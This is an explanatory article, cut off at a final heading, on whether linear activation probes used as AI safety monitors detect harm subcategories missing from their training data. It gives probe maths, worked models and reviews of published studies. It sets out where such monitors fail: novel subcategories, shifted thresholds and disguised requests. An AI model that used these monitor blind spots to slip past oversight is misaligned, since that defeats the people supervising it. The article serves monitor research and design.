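# Whether safety probes for broad harm categories detect unseen subcategories

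## Safety probes, harm taxonomies and the meaning of an unseen subcategory

A safety probe is a small classifier that reads a large language model's internal activations and estimates whether a request, or the model's answer to it, is harmful. Developers train the probe on examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless, then run it alongside the language model as a monitor. The harmful examples usually represent a broad category, such as cyberattacks or weapons, but they cannot cover every kind of harm in that category, and people who want to misuse a model have no reason to limit themselves to the kinds covered. It therefore matters in practice whether a probe also flags the kinds left out of its training data. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as "left out".

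### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In the four open models that Tsatsos (2026) studied in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, an activation has between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers.

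A linear probe turns that vector into a single score:

p = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot product w·x multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds the results. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) then maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88 and a total of −2 gives 0.12. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the score depends only on how far the activation lies along it. A new kind of harm can raise the score only if it moves the activation along the direction that the old kinds produced, so it matters whether harms share a direction or each have their own.

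Training means choosing w and b, usually by logistic regression, which minimises the sum, over all training prompts, of −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), where y is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. Confident wrong scores add the most to this sum. A simpler method, which needs no search, sets w to the mean activation of the harmful examples minus the mean activation of the harmless ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, describe this probe and a refinement that corrects for how widely the activations vary in each direction.

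Either way, w comes entirely from the training examples. If every harmful example is a request for a phishing email and no harmless example mentions email, the difference of means will include whatever the model computes about email.

A monitor must produce one decision for a prompt of many tokens, so its designer must also choose how to pool information across them. Tsatsos averages the activations of the last eight tokens. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared an average over the whole prompt with the maximum of a running average of token scores. The second method did better. They point out that the dangerous passage may be a tiny fraction of a long prompt, so a plain average dilutes its signal.

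Probes are attractive because they reuse computation that the monitored model has already done. A second language model could screen the conversation instead, but it would have to process everything from scratch. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds roughly 25% to the computation required. In the same work, linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the monitored model's size, with almost no extra computation. Google DeepMind and Reflection AI have since built probes for cyber misuse for the same reason, using more elaborate architectures than a single weighted sum.

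Tsatsos says training a probe also takes only a few hundred labelled examples, but a set that small cannot contain many kinds of cyberattack.

### Two harm taxonomies

A harm taxonomy lists kinds of harm, ideally as a tree with broad parent categories above narrower subcategories. Without such a list, one cannot say that a kind of harm is missing from the training data.

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) has only top-level harm categories, with no subcategories. The dataset contains 333,963 labelled question-and-answer pairs and 14 categories, from child abuse and self-harm to "Controversial Topics, Politics". Crowdworkers judged each pair as a whole, so a dangerous question with a responsible answer can count as safe. The categories overlap by design, and one pair can carry several labels. The labels for hate speech and for discrimination have a correlation of 0.408. The dataset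 has no category for cyberattacks. The annotation guide lists hacking under financial and property crime, while unauthorised access to personal data counts as a privacy violation.

CategoricalHarmfulQA (CatQA) has both broad harm categories and subcategories. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, built it from the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit in their policies, so it covers topics as different as retirement planning and ransomware. It has 11 parent categories with 5 subcategories each, 55 in all. Each subcategory has only 10 questions, so its measured detection rate can only change in steps of ten percentage points.

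The tree's categories also overlap. "Weapon" belongs to the parent Illegal Activity and "Weapon making" to the parent Physical Harm. Cyber harms fall under at least four parents: cybercrime under Illegal Activity, ransomware and spyware under Malware Viruses, phishing under Fraud/Deception, and data theft under Privacy Violation Activity. If a researcher removes "Weapon" from the training data and then tests on it, the weapon-making questions are still in the training data. Removing a whole parent does not rule out overlap either, since a probe trained without the Malware Viruses branch may still have trained on cybercrime. Holding out a label therefore does not guarantee that the test content is new, and someone has to read the neighbouring branches to check.

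### A running example

Suppose a developer trains a "cyberattacks" probe on the subcategories phishing, malware and credential theft. The developer then runs the probe on requests for help with a denial-of-service attack, in which the attacker makes a website or network unavailable, typically by flooding it with traffic.

Security specialists classify denial of service separately from credential theft. MITRE ATT&CK's *Network Denial of Service*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists the attack under the tactic "Impact", with availability as the type of impact. Stealing account names and passwords belongs to a separate tactic, which the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, reproduces in *Credential Access (TA0006)*. Credential theft gives the attacker access to a system, whereas denial of service floods it with traffic so that other people can't use it, which requires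 no stolen password or deceived employee. Denial of service shares something more abstract with the training subcategories, something like the intent to damage or abuse a computer system without its owner's permission. A probe could have learned to detect that intent, but it could equally have learned to respond to passwords, attachments and fake login pages.

The harmless training examples matter as much as the harmful ones. If they are all recipes and homework questions, the probe may flag anything that sounds technical, including both denial-of-service requests and questions about configuring a firewall. The remedy is to use matched benign examples, which are harmless prompts on the same topic and in the same form as the harmful ones, such as an administrator asking how to keep a site running through a flood of traffic. XSTest, the prompt set Tsatsos trained on, matches prompts by single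 words, pairing a question about killing a Python process with one about killing a person.

### What can be new about a test

"Unseen" can mean at least five different things. For the cyberattacks probe they look like this:

| Kind of novelty | What the probe meets |
|---|---|
| New prompts from a seen subcategory | Phishing requests that were not in the training set |
| Held-out subcategory of a seen parent | Denial-of-service requests |
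| Held-out parent category | Requests about building weapons |
| New dataset or format | Phishing requests from another benchmark, or inside a very long document |
| Disguised request | A phishing request wrapped in role-play or a cipher |

An ordinary train-test split measures how well a probe handles new prompts from a subcategory it has seen. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained one linear probe for each of CatQA's 55 subcategories, using the subcategory's ten harmful questions and ten ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They set aside a tenth of the data for testing, or two prompts per subcategory, and mean accuracy was 0.90. The figure for any one subcategory is rough with so few test prompts, but the average is respectable. It doesn't show whether a probe would detect an unseen subcategory such as denial of service, because each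 probe was tested only on the subcategory it was trained on.

A harder test used 100 harmful prompts from the HarmBench benchmark and 100 school mathematics problems as the harmless class. Mean accuracy fell to 0.65. This test differed from the earlier one in the source of the harmful prompts, the mix of harms and the harmless class, which had been general instructions. The classifier also changed, from one probe's score to the highest score among all 55 probes. Any of these changes could account for the drop, and the experiment gives no way to separate their effects. Tests described in the literature as "out-of-distribution" often change several things at once in this way.

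Other designs keep the broad subject fixed and vary the form of the attack. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues generated about 4,000 harmful test prompts by applying disguises (jailbreak templates, ciphers, other languages) to a fixed set of dangerous biology questions, and kept some of the disguises out of training. This is nearly the reverse of holding out a subcategory, so a probe could pass the test and still miss a new subject. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report separate error rates for short attacks, attacks spread over several turns, attacks buried in long contexts, and known jailbreaks. All of these concern cyber misuse, but none isolates a particular kind of cyberattack.

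Tsatsos comes closer to testing a held-out subcategory. He divided XSTest into eight groups of prompts, trained on seven and tested on the eighth, and repeated this for each group. But most of the groups are kinds of wording that can sound dangerous, such as homonyms and figurative language, rather than kinds of harm.

### Ranking and thresholds

Most studies summarise a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

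AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

S⁺ and S⁻ are the scores of the two examples. AUROC is 0.5 for chance ranking and 1 for perfect ranking. It needs no threshold, which makes it convenient for research but a poor description of a working monitor. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) notes that an operator "does not deploy an AUROC". The operator deploys a score with a cut-off, above which the system blocks the request or passes it to a second check.

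Recall at a fixed false-positive rate measures a probe's performance in that situation. It is the share of harmful examples the probe flags when its threshold is set to flag a chosen share of harmless examples, say 1%.

A calculation with invented numbers for the running example shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose the scores before the sigmoid are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is 0 for harmless inputs, 4 for the seen subcategories and 2 for denial of service. For two such distributions whose means differ by d, AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

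| Harmful requests | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, malware, credential theft | 0.998 | 95% | 82% |
| Denial of service | 0.92 | 37% | 14% |

At the stricter threshold, this probe would miss six out of seven denial-of-service requests, even though its AUROC of 0.92 on that held-out subcategory would look like successful generalisation in most papers.

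Real monitors with a high AUROC can also miss many positives when false alarms are limited. On a benchmark of high-stakes prompts, Gao's monitor, which combined activations with features of the visible text, reached an AUROC of 0.957 but detected only 64% of positives at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. On a test of AI agents under attack, an activation monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 detected none of the 38 positives at the 5% setting. AUROC and detection rate can even move in opposite directions. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained spam probes on one to ten spam emails and tested them on text messages. Adding many harmless emails to the training set raised AUROC by 0.012 on average but lowered recall at 1% false positives by 0.031.

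Deployed monitors are set to low false-positive rates because nearly all traffic is harmless. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, a 1% false-positive rate means 10,000 wrongly flagged requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, and its final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) allowed a 5% false-positive rate, but on benign cases chosen to be difficult. These percentages are not comparable, because a false-positive rate depends on the harmless examples used to measure it. For example, at their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but between 29% and 42% of benign prompts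 that sounded harmful.

Unseen harms are also harder to detect because developers have to set the threshold on data they already have. Tsatsos chose a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic prompts in another benchmark, OR-Bench, depending on the model. The OR-Bench prompts scored lower as a group, which a developer with only XSTest could not have known.

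## Theory: when a direction learned from some harms must detect others

Suppose we apply the cyberattacks probe from the running example, with direction w, to denial-of-service requests, which it was not trained on. Let δ be the average activation of these harmful prompts minus the average activation of harmless prompts. The harmful prompts then score w·δ higher than the harmless ones on average. If δ is perpendicular to w, that gap is zero and the probe ranks denial-of-service requests against harmless prompts no better than chance, even if it is nearly perfect on phishing. If w·δ is negative, the ranking is worse than chance.

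### The alignment condition

The gap also has to be large compared with the spread of the scores. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, express this as a signal-to-noise ratio:

d = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class, averaged over the harmful and harmless classes, so the denominator is the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores are normally distributed, AUROC is Φ(d/√2), as in the earlier denial-of-service calculation, but d now comes from the geometry.

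Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive the matching error rate. Their setting has two attributes, shape and colour. A probe learns to tell squares from circles on red examples only and then has to do the same on blue ones. Write u_red for the mean of the red squares minus the mean of the red circles, and u_blue for the same difference among blue examples. The cosine of the angle between these two vectors is what Yang and colleagues call the abstraction score, α. Their Proposition 1 is

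error on blue ≈ Φ(−α‖u_blue‖ / 2σ_blue)

where ‖u_blue‖ is the length of the blue difference and σ_blue is the standard deviation of the blue scores within each shape. Replace shape with harmfulness and colour with subcategory, and the formula describes a phishing probe applied to denial of service. At α = 0 the error is 50%. It falls as α rises, and a negative α pushes it above 50%.

But a low cosine does not rule out good transfer, because the length of the shift and the noise also matter. Ying and colleagues trained probes on 24 datasets covering truthfulness, gender classification and general language tasks, and tested how well the cosine between two probes predicted transfer between their datasets. In the worst condition, the ordinary cosine explained only 6% of the variation in AUROC. A version that weights each direction by how much the target data vary along it explained at least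 93% in every condition. Most dimensions of an activation hardly matter for a given task, but the ordinary cosine counts them all equally. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the ordinary cosine between truth probes was near zero for most pairs of domains, yet transfer varied widely. A probe for definitional statements reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones, while a probe from a sycophancy dataset reached 0.60 on definitional statements.

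The weighted cosine can't predict how well a probe will detect a harm that nobody has collected examples of, because computing it requires labelled examples of that harm. A developer who had those examples could test the probe on them directly.

### A worked model

An idealised model makes it possible to see how alignment depends on the training set. Its numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not measurements.

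Let harmless prompts cluster around one point. Harmful prompts from subcategory k cluster around another point, shifted by

δ_k = s·h + t·c_k

Here h is a direction that all subcategories share, which might represent the intent to abuse a computer system. The direction c_k is specific to subcategory k; for phishing, it might represent emails and fake login pages. All these directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so s and t are the sizes of the shared and specific parts. Activations scatter around their cluster's centre with standard deviation σ in every direction (σ here is a number, not the sigmoid function).

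A mean-difference probe trained on equal numbers of prompts from n subcategories has the average of their shifts as its direction:

w = s·h + (t/n)(c_1 + … + c_n)

The shared part survives averaging intact, while each specific part shrinks to t/n. The squared length of w is s² + t²/n, so the scores have standard deviation σ√(s² + t²/n). An unseen subcategory overlaps with w only through h, which makes its gap w·δ equal to s². A seen subcategory also gets credit for its own specific part, and its gap is s² + t²/n. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation gives

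AUROC, unseen = Φ( s² / (σ√2·√(s² + t²/n)) )

AUROC, seen = Φ( √(s² + t²/n) / (σ√2) )

With s = 1, t = 2 and σ = 0.5, so that the specific part is twice the size of the shared one, the results are:

| Training subcategories | AUROC, unseen | AUROC, seen | Recall at 1% false positives, unseen | Recall at 1% false positives, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.999 | 8% | 98% |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 18% | 69% |
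| 16 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 30% | 46% |
| No limit | 0.92 | 0.92 | 37% | 37% |

The cyberattacks probe, with its three training subcategories, would have an AUROC of 0.82 on denial of service and catch 15% of the requests.

Performance on seen subcategories falls as the training set gets broader, because w loses the cues specific to each one. A developer who looks only at the ordinary test score would therefore conclude that each added subcategory makes the probe worse. The formulas assume that the averages are exact, so they don't include the number of examples per subcategory. Ten thousand more phishing emails would make the estimate of phishing's shift more precise but would not reduce the phishing-specific cues in w.

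Training on more subcategories also improves detection only up to a limit. With unlimited subcategories, w points exactly along h, but the probe still misses 63% of harmful requests at the 1% setting because the shared signal is only twice the noise. If s is zero, AUROC on an unseen subcategory is 0.5 for every n.

In this model, the ordinary cosine between two probes is a poor guide to whether one detects the other's subcategory. Two probes trained on different single subcategories have a cosine of s²/(s² + t²), or 0.2, but each still detects the other's subcategory with an AUROC of 0.74.

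Correcting for the covariance of the activations does not help recover h from the same data. The training subcategories all have the same average score along w, so there is no extra spread in that direction to remove. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, propose a method that uses a label for each example's context (a subcategory, say) to learn a shared direction plus a perpendicular remainder for each context. They prove that, with unlimited data, the method recovers the true shared direction in a model nearly the same as the one above. The proof requires the specific parts to cancel out in some weighted sum whose weights add to one. Perpendicular c_k can never cancel like that, so the guarantee doesn't cover the model above.

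This is because each training shift δ_k equals w plus a remainder perpendicular to w, so the training shifts are equally consistent with w or h being the shared direction. Distinguishing the two requires data from another subcategory or better harmless examples.

### What matched benign examples change

So far the harmless prompts have had nothing to do with cyberattacks, so all of c_k entered the probe's direction. Suppose the developer instead pairs each request for a phishing email with a harmless prompt about phishing, such as an office manager asking how to teach staff to recognise it. Both prompts mention emails and login pages, so the subtraction cancels the part of the activation that reflects them.

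In the model, matching reduces t. Only the ratio t²/n enters the formulas for unseen harms, so halving t helps as much as quadrupling the number of subcategories. Four matched subcategories with t = 1 give the same 0.90 AUROC and 30% recall as sixteen unmatched ones with t = 2.

The unmatched probe also raises false alarms that an evaluation on ordinary harmless prompts would miss. If c_k reflects only the topic, the probe with four subcategories scores a harmless question about phishing t²/n = 1 above an ordinary harmless prompt, and it scores a real request for a denial-of-service attack s² = 1 above the same baseline. The probe therefore cannot distinguish the two groups, and at the 1% setting it flags 18% of each.

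Matching is unlikely to bring t to zero in practice, because a harmless counterpart does not cancel the way an attack harms people. Phishing deceives them, while denial of service cuts them off from a service.

It can also shrink s. Cyberattacks have a technical vocabulary in common as well as an intent, and a probe trained against recipes and homework questions will use both. Split the shared shift of length 1 into two perpendicular parts, 0.8 for the topic of computer security and 0.6 for harmful intent. If matching removes all the topic terms, only intent remains in w. For a probe with four subcategories, AUROC on denial of service against ordinary harmless prompts then drops from 0.84 to 0.80. Against administrators' questions about denial of service it rises from 0.64 to 0.80. A test set of recipes and homework questions would favour the probe that mistakes administrators for attackers.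 (Whether real probes rely on topic this much is an empirical matter, and controlled tests address it.)

### When the ranking survives and the threshold fails

A monitor applied to a new subcategory still uses the threshold set on the old ones. Proposition 1 of Yang and colleagues does not cover this case, because its proof measures every blue example from the midpoint between the blue squares and the blue circles. That amounts to refitting the threshold for the new context, which a developer with no denial-of-service examples cannot do.

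In the worked model, a probe trained only on phishing and applied to denial of service misclassifies 33% of prompts in each class if the developer refits the threshold. If the developer keeps the old threshold, halfway between the harmless prompts and the phishing requests, the probe ranks the prompts the same way but catches only 9% of denial-of-service requests.

A threshold can also fail because all the scores shift together. Requests about network traffic might be longer or more technical than the training prompts, which could raise or lower harmful and harmless scores by the same amount. For the probe with four subcategories and a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, recall falls from 18% to 3% if both sets of scores fall by one standard deviation. If both rise by one standard deviation, the false-positive rate increases from 1% to 9%. AUROC within the new context is 0.84 in either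 case.

An experiment on images shows the same kind of failure in a real network. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) used linear probes on DINOv3, a vision model, to predict positions in scenes drawn in two visual styles. When probes for animal position were trained on one style and tested on the other, their predictions had a correlation of about 0.76 with the true positions. But the R² was −58.8, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. Rescaling the predictions using half of the new style's data raised R² to 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other, so the correction required examples from the new style.

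### Hierarchies, lists and combinations

Everything above assumes that a shared direction h exists. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect one, at least for some categories. It defines the vector of a concept such as "animal" by its effect on the next word. Adding the vector to the final activation must make animal words more likely without changing the odds of "mammal" words against "bird" words. It follows that every animal word, whether "cat" or "dog", has the same dot product with the animal vector, and that the mammal vector is the animal vector plus a perpendicular remainder. The worked model has the same structure, with the parent category's vector as h and the remainders as t·c_k. If a language model represented "cyberattack" in this way, a probe whose direction matched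 the parent's vector would score denial of service as highly as phishing.

Park and colleagues tested the theory on the language model Gemma-2B, using categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They estimated a vector for each of 593 noun categories from 70% of the category's words. The remaining words mostly scored close to the predicted value, and random words scored close to zero. This result is only limited encouragement for safety probes, because they split each category by word and not by branch. The training words for "animal" could include mammals, birds and fish, so the test is equivalent to testing a safety probe on new prompts from subcategories it has already seen.

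The theory also concerns single words at the model's final layer, whereas a safety probe is applied to whole requests, usually at an internal layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that the method cannot place Babe Ruth among baseball players, because his name takes more than one token.

There has been a dispute over how much of this geometry is real. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the same perpendicular pattern for nonsense categories and for random, untrained word vectors. The post attributes the pattern to the high dimension of the space and to a preprocessing step that makes word vectors as perpendicular as possible. Park replied with a further control that shuffled the words among categories. The pattern persisted as long as every word in a child category was also in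 its parent's word list. When the parent and child estimates used separately drawn samples of words, the pattern vanished for shuffled categories but remained for real ones.

That dispute matters less for probes than it may seem, because the perpendicular remainders contribute nothing to transfer, which depends entirely on the shared component. The shuffled categories also provide evidence about that component. Their held-out words scored close to zero, so a vector fitted to some words in an arbitrary collection did not detect the rest.

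The LessWrong post illustrates the reason with a vocabulary of six letters whose vectors are perpendicular. Three of the letters, a, b and c, are defined as "bleggs", and the sum of their vectors detects all three. A detector trained only on a and b would be the sum of those two vectors, which has a dot product of zero with c, so it would miss c. This is the worked model with s = 0.

Some categories in harm taxonomies group acts by legal status, as "Illegal Activity" does, or by a company's policy, as a list of prohibited uses does. A model need not have a single direction for such a list, although training it to refuse everything on the list might create one.

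Karlekar and colleagues simulated the extreme case by adding artificial concept signals to real activations from the language model GPT-2, so that two contexts had conflicting directions and no useful shared one. On test data that reversed the training correlation between context and label, the best single-direction method reached 58% accuracy. Methods that learned a direction for each context and were given each example's context reached between 92% and 96%, but they would have no learned direction for an unseen subcategory.

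Even where a shared direction exists, it may not represent harm. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, observe that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. They prove that, for an idealised tree, this tendency is enough for the main directions of variation among word vectors to separate broad branches first and finer ones later. They find the same pattern in word2vec, a much simpler model of word meaning, and in Gemma 2B. So "phishing" and "denial of service" could share a component only because the same articles mention both. Articles about defending networks also mention both, so matched benign examples remove this kind of component.

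A whole request has more structure than a word. It combines an action, an object and an intent, for instance to flood a hospital's server without its owner's permission. If the activation were simply a sum of one vector for each part, two requests that differed only in intent would always differ by the same vector, and α would be 1. Yang and colleagues describe departures from this with an interaction term. Let y be +1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a harmless one, and let z be +1 or −1 for two subcategories. The average activation is then

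f = f_0 + y·f_Y + z·f_Z + yz·f_YZ

The vector f_YZ is the part of the harm direction that changes from one subcategory to the other. When the four vectors are perpendicular, α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν is the squared length of f_YZ divided by that of f_Y.

Some harms depend on how features combine. It is harmful to tell a criminal gang about a security flaw or to hide the flaw from the software vendor, but harmless to tell the vendor or to hide the flaw from the gang. No weighted sum of the two features, "tell or hide" and "vendor or gang", can separate the harmful pairs from the harmless ones. A linear probe can detect this harm only if the language model has computed the combination and represents it along a separate direction.

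How much interaction remains after training is hard to predict. For a simplified linear network, Yang and colleagues prove that α ends at (1 − √(ν_x·ν_y))/(1 + √(ν_x·ν_y)), where ν_x and ν_y are the ratios in the inputs and in the training targets. If both ratios are 0.25, α ends at 0.6. Alignment becomes perfect if either ratio is zero, as ν_y is for tidy classification labels. But they note that ν_y can be substantial in next-token prediction, the task language models train on, so the theory does not imply that those models have a fully shared harm direction.

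### One parent probe or the highest of several

A developer who doubts that a shared direction exists can train one probe per subcategory and flag a prompt if any probe fires. This is equivalent to thresholding the highest score, as Shah and colleagues did with their 55 probes. This method doesn't require the seen harms to share a direction, but each added probe can raise more false alarms. If 55 probes each flagged 1% of harmless prompts independently, together they would flag about 42%. To bring the total back to 1%, each probe could flag only about 0.018%.

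In the worked model, both designs have a total false positive rate of 1%, so the comparison is fair. With four training subcategories, keeping that rate while taking the highest score requires raising the threshold on each probe from 2.33 to 2.80 standard deviations above the harmless mean.

| Design, four training subcategories | Recall, seen | Recall, unseen |
|---|---|---|
| One parent probe | 69% | 18% |
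| Highest of four subcategory probes | 95% | 10% |

The separate probes are much better on the harms they trained on, because each keeps its own specific cue at full strength. On an unseen subcategory, those cues lengthen each probe's direction without helping detection, and the higher threshold causes further misses. A developer who compared the designs only on seen harms would choose the separate probes, even though they nearly halve recall on new harms.

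The comparison changes if the new harm resembles one particular training harm. Suppose the specific part of the unseen subcategory has a cosine of 0.5 with the specific part of one training subcategory, as requests for fraudulent text messages might have with requests for phishing emails. The parent probe keeps that training subcategory's cue at a quarter of its strength and catches 42% of the new requests. The highest-score rule catches 48%, because the nearest subcategory probe keeps the cue at full strength.

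## Measurements of how harm subcategories are arranged in activation space

The worked model uses the sizes of the shared and specific parts of a harm direction. Three studies of open-weight language models provide evidence about these sizes. One compared 55 subcategories, another followed seven broader categories through a model's training, and the third looked for a single direction for harmful requests in 12 models. The studies report ranks, angles and cosines, all of which depend on the harmless prompts the researchers chose for contrast.

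### Fifty-five nearly parallel probes

Shah and colleagues trained their 55 CatQA probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the output of each layer's attention step, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. To find out how many different directions the probes had learned, they stacked the 55 weight vectors into a matrix and computed its singular value decomposition. This finds the direction that accounts for as much of the vectors' total squared length as possible, then the best direction perpendicular to it, and so on. The squared singular values σ₁², σ₂², … are the amounts each direction accounts for. The effective rank is the smallest m for which

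(σ₁² + … + σ_m²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ

where τ is a chosen share of the total, called the energy.

At τ = 0.95, the effective rank was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. In those rank-1 layers, if the weight vectors are about equally long, a typical probe lies within about 13 degrees of the dominant direction, and two typical probes have a cosine similarity of about 0.95. Taken at face value, this means a phishing probe would be almost the same classifier as a denial-of-service probe, so probes should detect unseen subcategories well.

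Other results from the same experiments cast doubt on that reading. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a second probe on what was left. Mean accuracy dropped only from 0.90 to 0.87, so the harmful and harmless prompts also differed along other directions. The second probes were also nearly parallel to one another, with an effective rank of 1 at 84% of energy in every layer.

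Each subcategory had two test prompts, so a probe that classified whole prompts could only score 0%, 50% or 100% on each. Every subcategory scored above 84%, and the mean was about 90%, so accuracy must have been measured over individual tokens. Tokens from the same prompt are not independent, and a probe trained this way learns to classify every token of a harmful question as harmful, even words such as "the".

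The probes' highest-scoring words in 300 prompts from another dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, fit that suspicion. The weapon probe at layer 16 and the data-theft probe at layer 19 share nine of their top ten words, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". The remaining word is "terrorism" for the weapon probe and "hardware" for the data-theft probe.

CatQA's 55 subcategories also include tax planning, retirement planning and lobbying. If all the probes are nearly parallel, the tax-planning probe points in almost the same direction as the probes for weapons and racial hatred. It is hard to see what kind of harm these subcategories share, so the similarity may come from the harmless examples that their probes have in common.

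### What a shared benign set does to the geometry

If many mean-difference probes use the same harmless prompts, their directions all start from the same place, and that alone makes them look alike.

Suppose each subcategory's average activation lies at a distance r from the centre of all CatQA questions, and the Alpaca average lies at a distance g from that centre, with all these displacements perpendicular to one another. Any two probes then share only the component of length g between the Alpaca average and the centre, so their cosine is g²/(g² + r²). For n probes, the dominant direction's share of the energy is (g² + r²/n)/(g² + r²).

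| g/r | Cosine between two probes | Energy in the dominant direction, 55 probes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 51% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.94 | 94% |
| 5 | 0.96 | 96% |

For mean-difference probes, an effective rank of 1 at 95% of energy would only mean that the Alpaca prompts lie at least 4.3 times as far from the CatQA questions as the subcategories lie from their own centre, whatever the cause of that distance. (Shah and colleagues trained their probes by gradient descent, so the figure is approximate for their probes.) Harm may account for part of the distance, but CatQA's questions also differ from Alpaca's general instructions in subject and format, and these differences contribute too.

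Sampling error in the ten-prompt averages also contributes to the similarity between probes, because the error in the Alpaca average enters all 55 directions identically. Even if the harmful and harmless prompts were drawn at random from the same source, two such probes would have an expected cosine of about 0.5.

Shah and colleagues did not train control probes for 55 harmless topics, such as gardening and chess, against the same ten Alpaca prompts. If such probes also turned out to be nearly parallel, the low rank would be unrelated to harm.

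On other data, the probes' mean accuracy fell to 0.65. Because the 55 probes are nearly parallel, flagging a prompt by its highest score among them should differ little from using one probe. On Llama, the combined classifier mostly kept its accuracy on the school mathematics problems, but its accuracy on HarmBench's harmful prompts fell in the early and late layers. On a second model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, HarmBench accuracy was much lower overall. A probe that had partly learned to tell CatQA questions from Alpaca instructions would fail in this way, since HarmBench prompts are mostly instructions too, whereas a single direction for harm in general should have done better.

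The shared contrast set also hides structure. When Shah and colleagues grouped the weight vectors with a clustering algorithm, the groups did not match CatQA's 11 parent categories. Agreement, on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, averaged 0.0003 across layers and never exceeded 0.072. The clustering therefore shows no sign of a separate direction for each parent category, which a "cyberattacks" probe would need. But with ten prompts per subcategory and one large common component, it could easily have missed a modest similarity among subcategories of the same parent.

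### Seven categories followed through training

Maruyama and Pace, in a 2026 report on the forum LessWrong, used far more data per category and studied 39 saved copies of Olmo 3 7B, from random initial weights to the finished chat model. For each of the seven most common BeaverTails categories, they computed a mean-difference direction from 1,000 harmful prompts, again with Alpaca as the contrast, and kept 150 prompts for testing. They took all activations from layer 15, which separated harmful from harmless prompts best in the finished model.

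Of the seven directions, those for violence, drugs and weapons, financial crime and non-violent crime formed a fairly tight cluster. Those for hate speech and discrimination lay at intermediate distances, and the one for privacy violation stayed furthest away. The privacy and hate speech directions moved somewhat closer to the general harm direction when the developers fine-tuned the model on example conversations, but the seven directions never converged. Under the theory's alignment condition, a probe trained on violence and financial crime should transfer better to drug offences than to privacy violations.

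However, much of this arrangement was already visible at random initial weights. An untrained network has learned nothing about harm, but it converts different words into different vectors, so categories with similar vocabulary start out close together. BeaverTails also allows several labels per item, so two categories may look close partly because they contain some of the same prompts. Training changed the pattern considerably, mostly in the first 100,000 steps, so wording does not fully explain the final geometry. Interpreting a trained model's cosine similarities still requires comparing them with the untrained model's.

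Detection scores had the same problem. At random weights, the directions already separated harmful test prompts from Alpaca prompts with an AUROC of about 0.9. Maruyama and Pace then had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary. For some categories, AUROC in the early copies fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy, it stayed near 1 even at random weights, so the rewritten prompts still contained some surface cue. Privacy may therefore be the outlier in the geometry because of how people phrase such requests.

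The scores were more plausible when Maruyama and Pace used harmless counterparts that Wang and colleagues had made by replacing the harmful content of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts while keeping the sentence structure. Maruyama and Pace report that AUROC then started at roughly 0.5 to 0.7 and rose during training. When they switched to counterparts that were also paraphrased, AUROC was again high early in training, presumably because the harmful and harmless prompts again differed in phrasing.

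These last tests applied each category's direction to benchmarks that mix many harms, so they involve some transfer. They can't show whether the privacy direction detects violence or the violence direction detects privacy harms, because a mixed benchmark has only one overall score. Still, the rise during training on matched prompts is better evidence of a learned harm signal than any of the cosines.

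### Two ways of pooling, two directions

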